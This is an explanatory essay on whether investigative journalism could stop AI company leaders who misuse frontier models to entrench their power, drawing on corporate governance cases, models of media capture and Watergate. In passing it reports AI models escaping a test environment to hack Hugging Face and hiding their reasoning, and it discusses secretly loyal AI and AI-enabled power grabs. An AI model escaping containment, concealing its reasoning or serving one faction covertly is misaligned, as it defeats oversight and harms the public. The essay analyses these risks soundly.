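# Whether press exposure could stop an AI company leadership that has entrenched itself

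## What an entrenched AI company leadership is, and what it would mean to stop one

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few other companies build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Their executives decide how to train the models, which ones to sell, and who may use the versions the public never sees. Outsiders learn about many of these decisions only through leaks, so some campaigners want much more investigative reporting on the industry. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that events now move so fast that there will often be no time to wait for governments to act.

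In a hard case for that approach, a reporter publishes genuine documents showing that the leaders of one of these companies are misusing its models to gain power for themselves. People read the documents, but the leaders already control the company. This case is hypothetical, so evidence about what would happen next has to come from related cases of presidents and prime ministers whom the press exposed, and of company chiefs who lost their jobs and sometimes got them back.

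### Publishing and acting

Exposure means journalists publishing facts about leaders' conduct that the leaders wanted kept secret. A company's own announcement does not count, even an embarrassing one such as OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Axios story of November 2026 comes closer. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Axios drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models that hid how they reached their answers. Employees also said they feared that their leaders would put profit before safety. But the story as IBTimes UK relays it is much more about models and worries than about anything a particular executive did.

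Journalists can publish what they find, but they have no formal power to subpoena records, dismiss executives or arrest anyone. Those powers belong to acting institutions, which are bodies with legal power to remove, compel or punish a leader, such as a board, a court, a prosecutor, a regulator or a legislature.

In November 2026, Nvidia, whose chips much of the AI industry runs on, faced both press exposure and a legal investigation. The New York Times reported allegations about the personal relationships of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, citing people who had worked at the company. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report. On 19 November, the California attorney general, Rob Bonta, served Nvidia with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026) explains that Bonta wanted to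 know whether Nvidia's chips or confidential information had reached China, and what the company had told investors. Nvidia is free to ignore a reporter's questions but is legally required to respond to a subpoena.

Journalists also depend on people inside the company, whom the company can dismiss. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. An OpenAI spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, thought it looked like the firing of whistleblowers. It is hard to judge between them, because the outside organisation was not a newspaper and OpenAI did not say what the information was. Either way, colleagues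 who were thinking of talking to a reporter had reason to fear losing their jobs.

### Three forms of entrenchment

In an ordinary company, a scandal endangers the chief executive because the board can dismiss him and shareholders can replace a board that refuses to. A leadership is entrenched when the people formally entitled to remove or restrain it cannot or will not do so. Facts uncovered by a reporter may persuade a director who is unwilling to act, but they don't help one whose vote doesn't count.

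Control by votes is entrenchment through share voting rights, board appointments or company statutes. Under the charter that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, proposed before its 2026 share offering, only the holders of Class B shares could remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and Musk holds most of those shares. Each Class B share carries ten votes, while each Class A share, the kind offered to the public, carries one. Fortune (2026) put Musk's holding at 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a protest letter from the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other asset owners, uses a later version of the filing and gives 85.1% of the votes, rising to 88.4%. All of these figures are far above half, so the difference hardly affects who can dismiss Musk.

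Many founders hold shares with extra votes, and who holds the votes differs from one AI company to the next. Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* points out that boards elsewhere typically keep the formal authority to remove a chief executive, even when the founder outvotes everyone else. A SpaceX director who read damning documents about Musk would have no authority to remove him. Musk's voting control shuts out the board and outside shareholders, but a criminal investigation can go ahead regardless. The Council of Institutional Investors also objected to bylaws that would restrict shareholders' own lawsuits by sending nearly all their claims to one Texas court or to compulsory arbitration, and by barring them from suing as a group.

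In control by dependence, a leader is entrenched because investors, staff, customers or the government believe they would lose too much if the leader went. Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November 2026 and voted unanimously to reinstate him on 22 November, after more than 200,000 people had signed an open letter supporting him. President Trump then posted that "The Country needs Jensen's leadership at NVIDIA" (CityNews, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president*, 2026).

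Whether dependence explains the board's vote is open to dispute. The directors said that meetings with Huang had satisfied them about his candour, and that information from government officials had convinced them his return posed no risk to national security. CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026) quotes a governance expert who instead saw a "lack of courage". Both could be partly right. Nobody disputes that the board had the power to keep Huang out and had used it. The comparison with the hypothetical case holds only for the way the pressure worked, because Nvidia makes chips and is not a frontier lab of the kind that case describes, and the reports about Huang did not concern misuse of AI.

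Control by AI entrenches a leader when AI systems loyal to that leader do work that once needed people who could refuse. A chief executive would have this control if AI systems wrote the company's code, ran its security and trained its next model so well that half the staff could resign in protest without stopping any of the work. No company is known to be in that position, and for now leaders depend heavily on their staff. One technologist estimated to a writer for Brookings, the Washington think tank, that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the writer adds that the number has since grown. Wiblin attributes much of the campaigners' success so far to this scarcity of skilled people, because companies are afraid that their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys and that hiring will suffer.

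The forms can combine, and two already do at SpaceX. In the risk section of its *S-1/A*, the registration document for its share offering, SpaceX warns investors that Musk will control the election of directors and that the company is "highly dependent" on his continued service. It adds that the search for a successor could be long and uncertain. Lawyers write such warnings to protect the company from lawsuits, and many founder-led firms include one like it, so this is weak evidence about how badly SpaceX would do without him. But investors do learn from it in advance what they stand to lose by turning against him. A leader with both protections could add the third as AI systems took over more of the work.

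Writers on AI risk take the hypothetical case seriously because seizing or keeping power illegitimately has required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers, officials, engineers and clerks could each refuse, stall or talk. If AI systems became capable enough to do their work, a few people could manage without them, and the refusals that used to defeat such attempts would never occur. Forethought, a research organisation, bases its report on AI-enabled coups (illegitimate seizures of power by a small group using advanced AI) on this claim. *AI-enabled power grabs*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists a seizure of control by AI developers as one of three pathways to a power grab. It also raises the possibility of secret loyalty, in which an AI system is built to serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve everyone.

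Estimates of how likely this is are guesses, and are mostly presented that way. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, team members put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming AI systems don't take over first. Their estimates are higher when they include small groups as well as single leaders. A commenter on the LessWrong copy was more doubtful, guessing with low confidence that subtle political manipulation would multiply an already very small chance by ten at most, leaving it small. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports a milder worry from within the industry. Amodei was uneasy at how suddenly and accidentally power had concentrated there, though his own company adds to that concentration.

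### What "stopping" could mean

Stopping such a leadership could mean any of four results. The least demanding is that the conduct ends while the leaders stay. Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, found a similar result in Russia, where the investment fund Hermitage lobbied foreign newspapers to shame companies that violated corporate governance rules. Coverage in the British and American press made a violation more likely to be reversed. More scandalous violations might have both drawn more coverage and been reversed more often, even if coverage had no effect, so the study also used Hermitage's shareholdings at the start of the period to isolate coverage that came from the fund's interests rather than from the scandal itself. The effect remained. Coverage worked partly through the companies' reputation abroad and partly by forcing regulators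 to intervene, so even this modest result often required an institution to act.

A leadership can also stay in place under new rules. When Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, it set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security and began recruiting a chief compliance officer, according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*. This arrangement is clearly limited because the directors who will monitor Huang sit on the board that had just reinstated him.

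Stopping a leadership can also mean removing it. Richard Grasso, chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, lost his job in September 2003 after newspapers exposed his lavish pay. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, points out that the newspapers told the exchange's directors nothing new. Every director had voted for the pay, but many changed their position once the public knew about it.

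Lasting removal is a separate result and harder to achieve. Huang was out for eleven days. Anyone judging the power of the press on 12 November would have concluded that a newspaper had removed the head of one of the most valuable companies in the world, but he was back by the end of the month.

The first of these results is worth less when leaders misuse AI models to gain power than when they take excessive pay, because executives who stop under pressure keep the models, the staff and the computers, and can start again when attention moves on. New rules help only if somebody outside the leaders' control can check what the models are doing. Removal solves the problem if the leaders lose access to the systems along with their titles, and nobody brings them back.

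### Who applies the pressure

Between publication and any of these results lies pressure, and exposure can create it in reputational, investor and political form.

Employees, potential recruits, customers and professional peers apply reputational pressure by leaving, refusing to join or buy, or making their contempt known. Employees probably matter most at AI companies because they are scarce, as Brookings and Wiblin argue. They do not always need press coverage to succeed. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal messages to report a dispute that staff had already won, so its publication cannot have caused the result.

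Shareholders, lenders and the funds that might finance the next round can put pressure on a company by selling, withholding money or voting against directors. Where votes are useless, they can still write letters, as the pension funds did to SpaceX. Share price moves can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial public offering price for the first time on the day Axios published its story about dangerous unreleased models, but that was also the day after the news of Huang's return, and IBTimes UK did not link the fall to the story. Nvidia's case is clearer and favours the leader, since its shares rose by roughly a third in early trading on the morning the company announced Huang's return.

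Legislators, heads of government and, behind them, voters apply political pressure. After the Axios story, Casar called on Democrats to make oversight of the AI laboratories a priority, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii said it was "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year. Such statements can prompt an institution to act, but they do not have its powers. A single member of Congress can send a letter but cannot issue a subpoena, as a committee can. Politicians may also push the other way. Trump told CNBC that he believed his intervention with Nvidia had mattered. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked which officials had given the board information and what they had said, but the directors had already voted. Bonta's subpoena did not depend on who ran the company. Observer reported that his office said on 23 November that Huang's return left its questions open.

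## How a published fact becomes pressure on a leader

Several steps lie between a newspaper story and the removal of the leader it embarrasses, and different people control each one. An accurate, widely read story can still change nothing if a director, a witness or a judge does not act.

| Step | Who has to act | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists publish the fact | Sources, reporters, editors, owners | Sources fear dismissal; an owner or government suppresses the story |
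| Enough people believe it | Readers, staff, investors | The leader denies it and people trust the leader more |
| It becomes common knowledge | The same people, watching one another | People read it privately and can't tell what others think |
| An acting institution opens a case | A board, prosecutor, regulator or committee | It lacks authority, has other priorities or sides with the leader |
| It obtains evidence it can use | Investigators and witnesses | Witnesses stay silent; the company withholds or destroys records |
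| It imposes a sanction | Directors, judges, legislators | The votes fall short, or the penalty is too small to matter |
| The sanction holds | Appeal courts, successors, shareholders | An appeal, a pardon or a reinstatement reverses it |

Events don't always follow this order. Some leaders resign before any institution opens a case, and an investigation already under way can give a reporter the story. But embarrassment alone rarely moves entrenched leaders, so the later steps usually matter most in their case.

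### The price of silence

A leader who can prevent publication doesn't have to worry about the other six steps. Leaders can do this by open censorship or by media capture, in which a government or owner controls news outlets through ownership, advertising, licences or regulation. In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, Besley and Prat (2006) modelled media capture and showed that it costs more when there are more outlets.

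In their model, a politician who wants to be re-elected may be good or bad. If the politician is bad, there is some chance that all the outlets obtain proof of it. The politician knows what they have and privately offers each one a payment for silence. The payment may be cash, as in Peru under Alberto Fujimori, or something less direct, such as a regulation that helps the owner's other businesses. Outlets that accept suppress the story, while those that refuse publish it and split the audience and its revenue equally.

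A politician who wants to keep a story out of the press has to pay each outlet as if it alone held the story, not just for the share of the audience it would have had. Suppose there are six outlets and five have agreed to stay silent. The sixth would get the whole audience if it published, so it will refuse any offer worth less than that. Every outlet can reason this way, so the politician has to offer each of them that much.

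Besley and Prat write *n* for the number of outlets, *a* for what an outlet earns if it alone publishes, and *r* for what staying in office is worth to the politician. They add a transaction cost, *τ*, which is the amount the politician must spend for each unit of benefit that reaches an outlet. Laws against bribery raise it, for example. Silencing one outlet costs *τa*, and silencing all of them costs *nτa*. The politician pays only if the total is no more than *r*, so there are two possible outcomes:

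- if *n* ≤ *r*/(*τa*), the politician captures all the outlets;
- if *n* > *r*/(*τa*), the outlets stay independent and publish.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *r* is 100, *a* is 10 and *τ* is 2. Each outlet then costs 20 to silence, and *r*/(*τa*) is 5. A politician facing five outlets pays 100 and the story never appears. Silencing six would cost 120, more than office is worth, so the politician pays nobody and all six publish. If each outlet accepted compensation for only its share of the audience, silencing them all would cost 20 however many there were, and a sixth outlet would give no extra protection.

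The more valuable office is to a leader, the more outlets it takes to keep the press free. If that value, *r*, were 200, it would take eleven. Besley and Prat wrote about politicians, but the same reasoning suggests that a company chief who expected frontier models to bring lasting power would pay a great deal for silence. But a company has no broadcasting licences to grant, so its favours might be harder to deliver than a government's.

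In a later version of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, and the politician buys only the ones that investigate best. With the numbers above, the politician can afford five. The story therefore comes out only if the sixth-best newsroom can also find the proof, so one excellent newspaper protects the public less than its quality suggests.

Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Where the state owned a large share of the leading newspapers, the head of government had been in office for an average of 12.4 years, against 5.2 years elsewhere. They warn against reading this as cause and effect, since leaders who stay in office a long time may acquire newspapers. Their model assumes that one published story informs every voter. In a country where people trust only certain outlets, a leader may need to silence fewer of them.

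### Knowing that others know

A published fact becomes common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. People can then act on it together, which matters because most ways of pressing a leader are dangerous to try alone. An engineer who resigns in protest loses a job, but a hundred who resign on the same day may stop the company's work. Each engineer may therefore wait until enough others seem ready to resign. The number of others a person needs to see is called their threshold.

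Ten engineers might each be willing to resign once a certain number of the others have, with thresholds running from zero to nine. The engineer with a threshold of zero resigns first, which prompts the engineer with a threshold of one to resign, and so on until all ten have left. If the second engineer's threshold were two instead of one, only the first would resign and the other nine would stay. The two groups hold almost the same opinion of their chief executive, and a survey of their opinions would not reveal which group was about to walk out.

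Publishing a fact can change what people expect of each other even if they all knew it already. If ten engineers each read a leaked memo in private, none of them would know whether the others had seen it. After a front-page story, each would know that the others knew. Perhaps the New York Stock Exchange directors turned against Richard Grasso because each now expected the others to give way, though fear of embarrassment would also explain it.

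Bernburg writes in *Exposure to Scandal-Triggering Media Coverage and Subsequent Participation in Mass Protest* that protest crowds often form rapidly after scandals about injustice, with little sign of planning. He studied Iceland in April 2016, when journalists around the world published the Panama Papers, leaked files from a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. Huge protests followed reports about the Icelandic prime minister's family, and he stepped down two days after publication.

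A leader can block this step without disputing the published facts. In the invented example, firing the one engineer with a threshold of zero keeps the other nine from acting. Banning discussion on the company's internal message boards would also help the leader, because employees could no longer see one another's reactions there. If a story appears and nobody acts, everyone learns that nobody else acted, and the next story is less likely to prompt action.

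### What voters do with the facts

Elections offer the best tests of what information does by itself, because researchers can compare places where voters had it with places where they did not. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how randomly chosen municipalities spent federal money. It published the results and sent them to the media. Ferraz and Finan's *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008) compared municipalities audited before the 2004 municipal elections with municipalities that had the same level of reported corruption but were audited afterwards. Only voters in the first group could have read the audit before they voted. The study covered 373 municipalities, according to J-PAL's *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil*.

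Publication hurt corrupt mayors. In the working-paper version, Ferraz and Finan (2007) estimated that the audits cut an incumbent's likelihood of re-election by about 20 percent, and by more in towns with a radio station. The government chose the towns by lottery, so other differences between audited and unaudited towns probably don't explain the drop. The radio result is less certain because radio stations were not assigned at random, and towns that have one may differ in wealth or politics.

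In a later and much larger effort, Metaketa I, Dunning, Grossman and colleagues coordinated the design of seven randomised trials in six countries, each run by an independent team. The teams gave some voters information about their politicians' performance and compared their votes with those of people who received none. In *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (2019), Dunning and colleagues found no evidence overall that typical non-partisan campaigns of this kind change how people vote. *Metaketa I*, a brief from EGAP, the research network behind the trials, shows that both good and bad news changed support for the incumbent by close to zero.

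Several things could explain the gap between Brazil and the later trials. The Brazilian facts came from federal auditors and concerned corruption, and voters may take such findings more seriously than a civic group's general report on performance. Radio reaches a whole town at once, so listeners know their neighbours have heard the same report, while a voter reached by an information campaign may not know who else was. Rival candidates in Brazil could repeat the findings when campaigning. The Brazilian result may also be unusually large. EGAP warns against drawing conclusions from single, high-impact studies when researchers often leave null results unpublished.

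I would give the most weight to the source and the channel because both fit the radio finding, but the trials were not designed to settle the question.

Even the Brazilian result overstates what exposure can do to a company chief. An election makes voters decide on a fixed date, and nobody has to open a case or collect evidence that would satisfy a court. A chief executive whose shares outvote everyone else's never faces such a date.

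### Who answers the alarm

Where there is no election, someone with authority has to decide to investigate. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the United States Congress can supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for wrongdoing themselves. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for citizens or interest groups to complain, then respond. Waiting takes much less effort, so McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a Congress that seems to be neglecting its agencies may still control them.

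An exposé can serve as a fire alarm, but this kind of oversight has two weak points. Bawn notes in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that the people who sound alarms are by definition groups affected by an agency's decisions. They have their own interests in what they report, and they can only report harm they notice. A person whom a company manipulated with a secret AI model might never find out. Reporters can partly make up for this by investigating on behalf of people who don't know they were harmed.

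Exposure can also fail because no one acts on what was published. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that political scientists knew a lot about the rules that let Congress control agencies but far less about why individual legislators choose to step in. Every member of a committee may want an inquiry and still prefer that a colleague do the work and make the enemies.

A popular account of why officials respond to investigative journalism is that a story angers the public, who then press their representatives to act. Scholars call this the mobilization model. *The Journalism of Outrage* (Protess, Cook and colleagues, 1992) drew on a decade of research into American investigations and found that journalists often work with policymakers to set the agenda for reform, which makes public anger less central than the model suggests.

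In an unusual arrangement, reporters told some researchers about investigations before publication, so the researchers could survey people before and after a story appeared. Leff, Protess and Brooks (1986), in *Crusading journalism*, did this with a five-part television series about repeatedly brutal police officers, selecting Chicago-area viewers by dialling random telephone numbers. Cook, Tyler and colleagues (1983), in *Media and agenda setting*, found that a single media report changed how important both the public and government policymakers thought an issue was. Policy changed afterwards, but they concluded that collaboration between journalists and government staff had caused the change, not public opinion. Protess, Cook and colleagues (1987), in *The impact of investigative reporting on public opinion and policymaking*, found that an exposé about toxic waste had little effect on the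 public and more on policymakers, and that the reforms again came out of collaboration.

This is good evidence that reform can happen without a public uproar. It is weaker evidence that collaboration causes reform, because the officials most likely to help a reporter are those who already wanted a change. The subject of the reporting also matters, since an official can take credit for cleaning up toxic waste but would get much less for going after a company chief on whom the official's own government depends.

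Iceland looks like the clearest case for the mobilisation model, and Konieczna and Graves (2020) revisited it in *Everything Just Went Apeshit* to see whether the model held. Crowds did protest, but the study's interviews showed that reporters had worked hard to maximise the story's effect, and that a cycle of exchanges between media and politicians had begun well before publication. *From the Panama Papers to the Epstein Files*, published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, adds that mobilisation needs civil society groups that will support a story and keep pushing after it appears.

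### From an open case to a lasting sanction

An institution that opens a case does not automatically get the reporter's evidence. A journalist can promise a source anonymity and print what several unnamed people agree on, but a prosecutor usually needs a witness who will testify by name or documents that someone can authenticate. The employees who spoke to Axios about dangerous models would have to decide again whether to speak, this time under oath and with their employer's lawyers in the room. The company holds most of the records and can contest a demand for them for months while public attention moves elsewhere.

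Graves and Shabbir (2019), in *Gauging the Global Impacts of the 'Panama Papers' Three Years Later*, counted how often an exposé gets past each stage. For each of 88 jurisdictions where reporters had done significant work on the leak, they recorded whether at least one outcome of each kind had followed by March 2019.

| Outcome | Share of jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Some official deliberation, such as an inquiry or hearing | 45% |
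| At least one investigation | 34% |
| At least one new law, rule or similar reform | 18% |
| Threats, dismissals or other backlash against journalists | 17% |
| At least one public official out of office | 8% |
| Public demonstrations | 3% |

For every jurisdiction that lost an official, about four opened an investigation. Penalties for private companies and individuals were more common, and more than a third of the outcomes aimed at particular people or firms were tax enforcement. Graves and Shabbir found either no effect or only backlash in 34 jurisdictions, just under 40%. In one case of backlash, the Hong Kong newspaper *Ming Pao* fired a senior editor on the day it ran front-page reports about the leak, and attributed the dismissal to cost cutting.

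These figures describe something close to a best case. More than 500 reporters worked on the Panama Papers, and their outlets had published 4,700 stories by the end of 2016. The journalists recorded the outcomes themselves, so they may have missed some or claimed too much credit for others. The revelations also varied by country, so the papers may have revealed little wrongdoing in countries where nothing happened. With those cautions, the figures show that inquiries were far more common than removals.

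Even after a leader is removed, a board can reinstate them, and a court can overturn a penalty. A sanction lasts only if the people who imposed it, or their successors, continue to support it.

### A worked example

These invented probabilities illustrate how quickly the chance of a lasting sanction shrinks. Once a story is in print, enough people believe it with probability 0.8. If they do, an institution opens a case with probability 0.5. With a case open, it obtains usable evidence with probability 0.6, and with that evidence it imposes a sanction with probability 0.5. The sanction then holds with probability 0.7. Common knowledge has no separate probability because it is one of the things that decide whether an institution acts.

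The chance that every step succeeds is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.084, or about 8%. The match with the 8% of Panama Papers jurisdictions that saw an official leave office is a coincidence. The chain fails more than nine times in ten even though each step is at least as likely to succeed as to fail. If everyone believed the story, the total would rise only to 10.5%, whereas it would double to 16.8% if an institution were certain to open a case.

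Publishing more exposés of the same leader usually helps less than it would if each were an independent attempt, because they all run into the same board, prosecutors and courts. If ten exposés were independent, each with an 8.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 58%.

Suppose instead that in half of all cases the leader controls the institutions, and every attempt fails. In the other half each attempt succeeds 16.8% of the time, so a single attempt has the same 8.4% chance on average as before. Repetition now helps much less:

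| Number of exposés | Independent attempts | Leader controls the institutions in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 36% | 30% |
| 10 | 58% | 42% |
| 20 | 83% | 49% |
| 50 | 99% | just under 50% |

The last column never exceeds 50%, however many exposés are published. Each failed attempt also makes it more likely that the leader controls the institutions. After ten failures, that probability has risen from 50% to about 86%, and an eleventh attempt has only about a 2% chance of working. A campaigner would then do better to work on the institutions than on another story.

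After the Panama Papers, relatively wealthy democracies in Europe and North America tended to record reforms, investigations and penalties together, while China, Russia and Turkey recorded only backlash. Outcomes clustered to some extent by country, as one would expect if the same institutions decided what came of each story.

### What exposure can do on its own

Some people regard exposure itself as a sanction, because leaders care about their reputations and can lose recruits and customers. The fear of a story may also prevent misconduct that no one will ever count. Besley and Prat's model includes this deterrent effect. When outlets become better at catching bad politicians, the politicians steal less, which makes them harder to catch. But the outlets also catch more of those who still steal, so the number who lose office can rise or fall. A country without scandals may therefore have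 either a very independent press or a very obedient one. Groves, in *Information and Motivation*, distinguishes journalism that informs officials about what people want from journalism that motivates them with the threat of exposure.

In Besley and Prat's model, politicians behave better only because voters will remove them if the press catches them misbehaving. Without those voters, they no longer have that fear. Damage to reputation can still hurt someone who needs the good opinion of outsiders, as the Russian companies shamed in the foreign press did, though part of the effect there came from regulators.

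On a second view, exposure works only by prompting institutions to act. The studies of American investigations support this view, and so does the Panama Papers count, in which inquiries were far more common than demonstrations. Iceland's prime minister is harder to explain, since he resigned within two days and without a trial. But he depended on a parliament that could have voted him out, while a founder with most of the votes in a company does not depend on any comparable body. I think this view fits the evidence best for leaders who are determined to stay.

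The most pessimistic view is that exposure achieves little against entrenched leaders. The table of repeated attempts shows how that could be true even if exposure often works on other leaders. The weakness of this view is that it treats entrenchment as fixed. Where a leader's control rests on the directors' dependence, a story that makes their private doubts common knowledge could give them the confidence to act. The 50% ceiling likewise applies only if a leader who controls the institutions today still controls them when the next story appears.

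## Watergate: what the press did and what courts and Congress did

People who believe journalists can bring down a powerful leader usually cite Watergate. Aides to Richard Nixon, the Republican president, ran a campaign of spying and sabotage against his opponents, and Nixon directed the effort to hide it. He resigned in August 1974, 26 months after the Watergate burglary. For most of that time he was entrenched, because Congress had the power to remove him but would not use it.

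### A burglary and an election

On the night of 17 June 1972, a security guard at the Watergate office complex in Washington discovered a break-in and called the police, who arrested five men in the headquarters of the Democratic National Committee. According to the U.S. Senate's *Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities*, the men had surveillance equipment and more than $3,500 in cash, and the FBI began investigating before they appeared in court. Law enforcement therefore had an open case and suspects in custody before any newspaper had published a story.

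The journalist Edward Jay Epstein wrote in an article carried by the University Daily Kansan (1973) that the FBI and federal prosecutors had almost all the pertinent facts within a week. Agents took five days to trace the burglars' $100 bills to a Miami bank. An address book led them to E. Howard Hunt, a White House consultant. Alfred Baldwin, who had monitored the wiretaps, became a prosecution witness and named Hunt and G. Gordon Liddy, a lawyer for Nixon's campaign, as leaders of the operation. But prosecutors charged only Hunt, Liddy and the five burglars.

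In the first six months, the Washington Post published some 200 articles about Watergate, more than twice as many as the New York Times, according to a count from Louis Liebovich of the University of Illinois cited in *Watergate Revisited* (Feldstein, 2004). *Ben Bradlee and Watergate* (McCartney, 1973) credits the Post with being the first to connect the burglary to the White House, to show that campaign money was involved, and to implicate both John Mitchell, a former attorney general, and H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff. Its two main reporters, Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein, had time to do this work. In *The press and Watergate*, a Behind the Lines broadcast, a reporter recalled that the paper kept them on the story through July 1972, when they had little to publish, and that a small newsroom could not have done the same.

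The White House denied everything and went after the Post. In Besley and Prat's model, a politician buys the press's silence. Nixon tried to get it by threatening the owner's television business, privately promising "damnable, damnable problems" when the Post's licences came up for renewal, but the paper kept publishing. Few others pursued the story. Fewer than 15 of more than 430 reporters in Washington worked exclusively on it in the months after the break-in, according to the historian Stanley Kutler, quoted by Feldstein. *A Study in Mythology* (Schudson 1992) records that the Post's publisher, Katharine Graham, asked her editor, Ben Bradlee, where everybody else was if the story was so good.

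On 25 October the Post reported that Hugh Sloan, the campaign's former treasurer, had tied Haldeman to a secret fund in his testimony. Sloan denied saying so, and the White House used his denial to attack the paper. Epstein found that the Post had wrongly attributed the claim to Sloan's testimony but that the claim was basically true, which became clear only half a year later. By then Nixon had won a second term in a landslide. Murray (2017), in *Public Opinion on Impeachment*, puts his approval rating between 57% and 62% throughout the second half of 1972. Five months of prominent, mostly accurate coverage had not visibly hurt him with voters.

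### A judge, a letter and a committee

The seven defendants came before John Sirica, chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, in January 1973. Five pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Liddy and James McCord, the campaign's security chief. Sirica said openly that he doubted he had heard all the facts. Before sentencing the men, he urged them to cooperate with an inquiry the Senate was about to begin.

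In March McCord wrote to Sirica that witnesses had lied at the trial and that the defendants had come under political pressure to plead guilty and stay silent. Sirica read the letter aloud in court. A reporter could have offered McCord anonymity, but Sirica could decide how long McCord spent in prison. As Epstein noted, McCord's evidence was mostly hearsay. The fuller account came when John Dean, the White House counsel, began talking to prosecutors. On 30 April Nixon announced that Dean, Haldeman and John Ehrlichman, another senior aide, were leaving.

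The Senate had meanwhile voted 77 to 0 to set up a select committee, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*. The committee, chaired by the North Carolina Democrat Sam Ervin, could subpoena witnesses and documents, and it questioned Nixon's aides on live television from May. People who had read about Watergate in private could now assume that their neighbours were watching too. Kohut (2014), in *How the Watergate crisis eroded public support for Richard Nixon*, reports that 71% of Americans told Gallup pollsters they had watched the hearings live. The share who thought Watergate was a serious matter, not just politics, rose from 31% to 53%.

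In July a former aide, Alexander Butterfield, told the committee that Nixon had been recording conversations in the White House. Woodward had already received a tip about the recordings. According to the media historian W. Joseph Campbell, Bradlee told Woodward to see what more he could find out but added, "I wouldn't bust one on it", and the reporters dropped it.

### The fight over the tapes

After revealing that the tapes existed, the committee subpoenaed them. Nixon refused to hand them over, and on 9 August 1973 the committee sued him. The district court ruled that it had no jurisdiction, and the appeals court agreed.

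Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor whom Attorney General Elliot Richardson had appointed in May, had a stronger legal position because he wanted the tapes for a criminal investigation. When the courts ruled in his favour that October, Nixon ordered Richardson to dismiss him. Richardson resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox. Journalists called that evening, 20 October, the Saturday Night Massacre. Three days later House Democrats introduced 22 resolutions related to impeachment, and Nixon agreed the same day to surrender the tapes Cox had sought, according to *Presidents and Impeachment* on the history blog Potus Geeks. Bork soon appointed a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski.

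Nixon had enough control over the Justice Department to get rid of Cox, but he had no control over the judge, the grand jury or Congress, so the case continued.

On 1 March 1974 the grand jury indicted seven people for offences that included conspiracy to obstruct justice. It also named Nixon as a co-conspirator without charging him, according to the court opinion published by FindLaw. Jaworski then obtained a subpoena for more recordings under a rule of criminal procedure that lets prosecutors demand specific evidence before a trial. Nixon claimed executive privilege, a president's right to keep conversations with advisers confidential. On 24 July the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him in *United States v. Nixon* (1974). The justices accepted that confidentiality mattered, but not that it gave a president absolute immunity from a court's demand for evidence.

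Within a week, the House Judiciary Committee adopted articles of impeachment for obstruction of justice by 27 votes to 11, for abuse of power by 28 to 10, and for defiance of the committee's subpoenas by 21 to 17. The committee had only 21 Democrats, so at least six Republicans voted for the first article and at least seven for the second. The Nevada Appeal (1974) reported that Nixon's lawyer delivered the first 20 of 64 tapes to Sirica on 30 July, the day of the last vote. This timing conflicts with the Senate's account, in which the committee acted on the newly surrendered recordings.

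The decisive recording became public on 5 August. It showed that Nixon had agreed, six days after the burglary, to a plan to deter the FBI from pursuing its investigation. His support in Congress almost disappeared, according to Teaching American History's *United States v. Nixon*. He announced his resignation three days later and left office on 9 August, before the full House had voted on impeachment.

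### What the polls followed

Gallup's ratings, as Kohut and Murray report them, did not move in step with demands for Nixon's removal.

| Date | Approved of Nixon | Wanted him removed | Recent events |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1973 | 68% | Gallup had not yet asked | Second inauguration |
| April 1973 | 48% | Gallup had not yet asked | Resignations of top aides |
| August 1973 | 31% | 26% | Senate hearings; discovery of the tapes |
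| November 1973 | 27% | 38% | Dismissal of Cox |
| Early August 1974 | 24% | 57% | Supreme Court ruling; committee votes |

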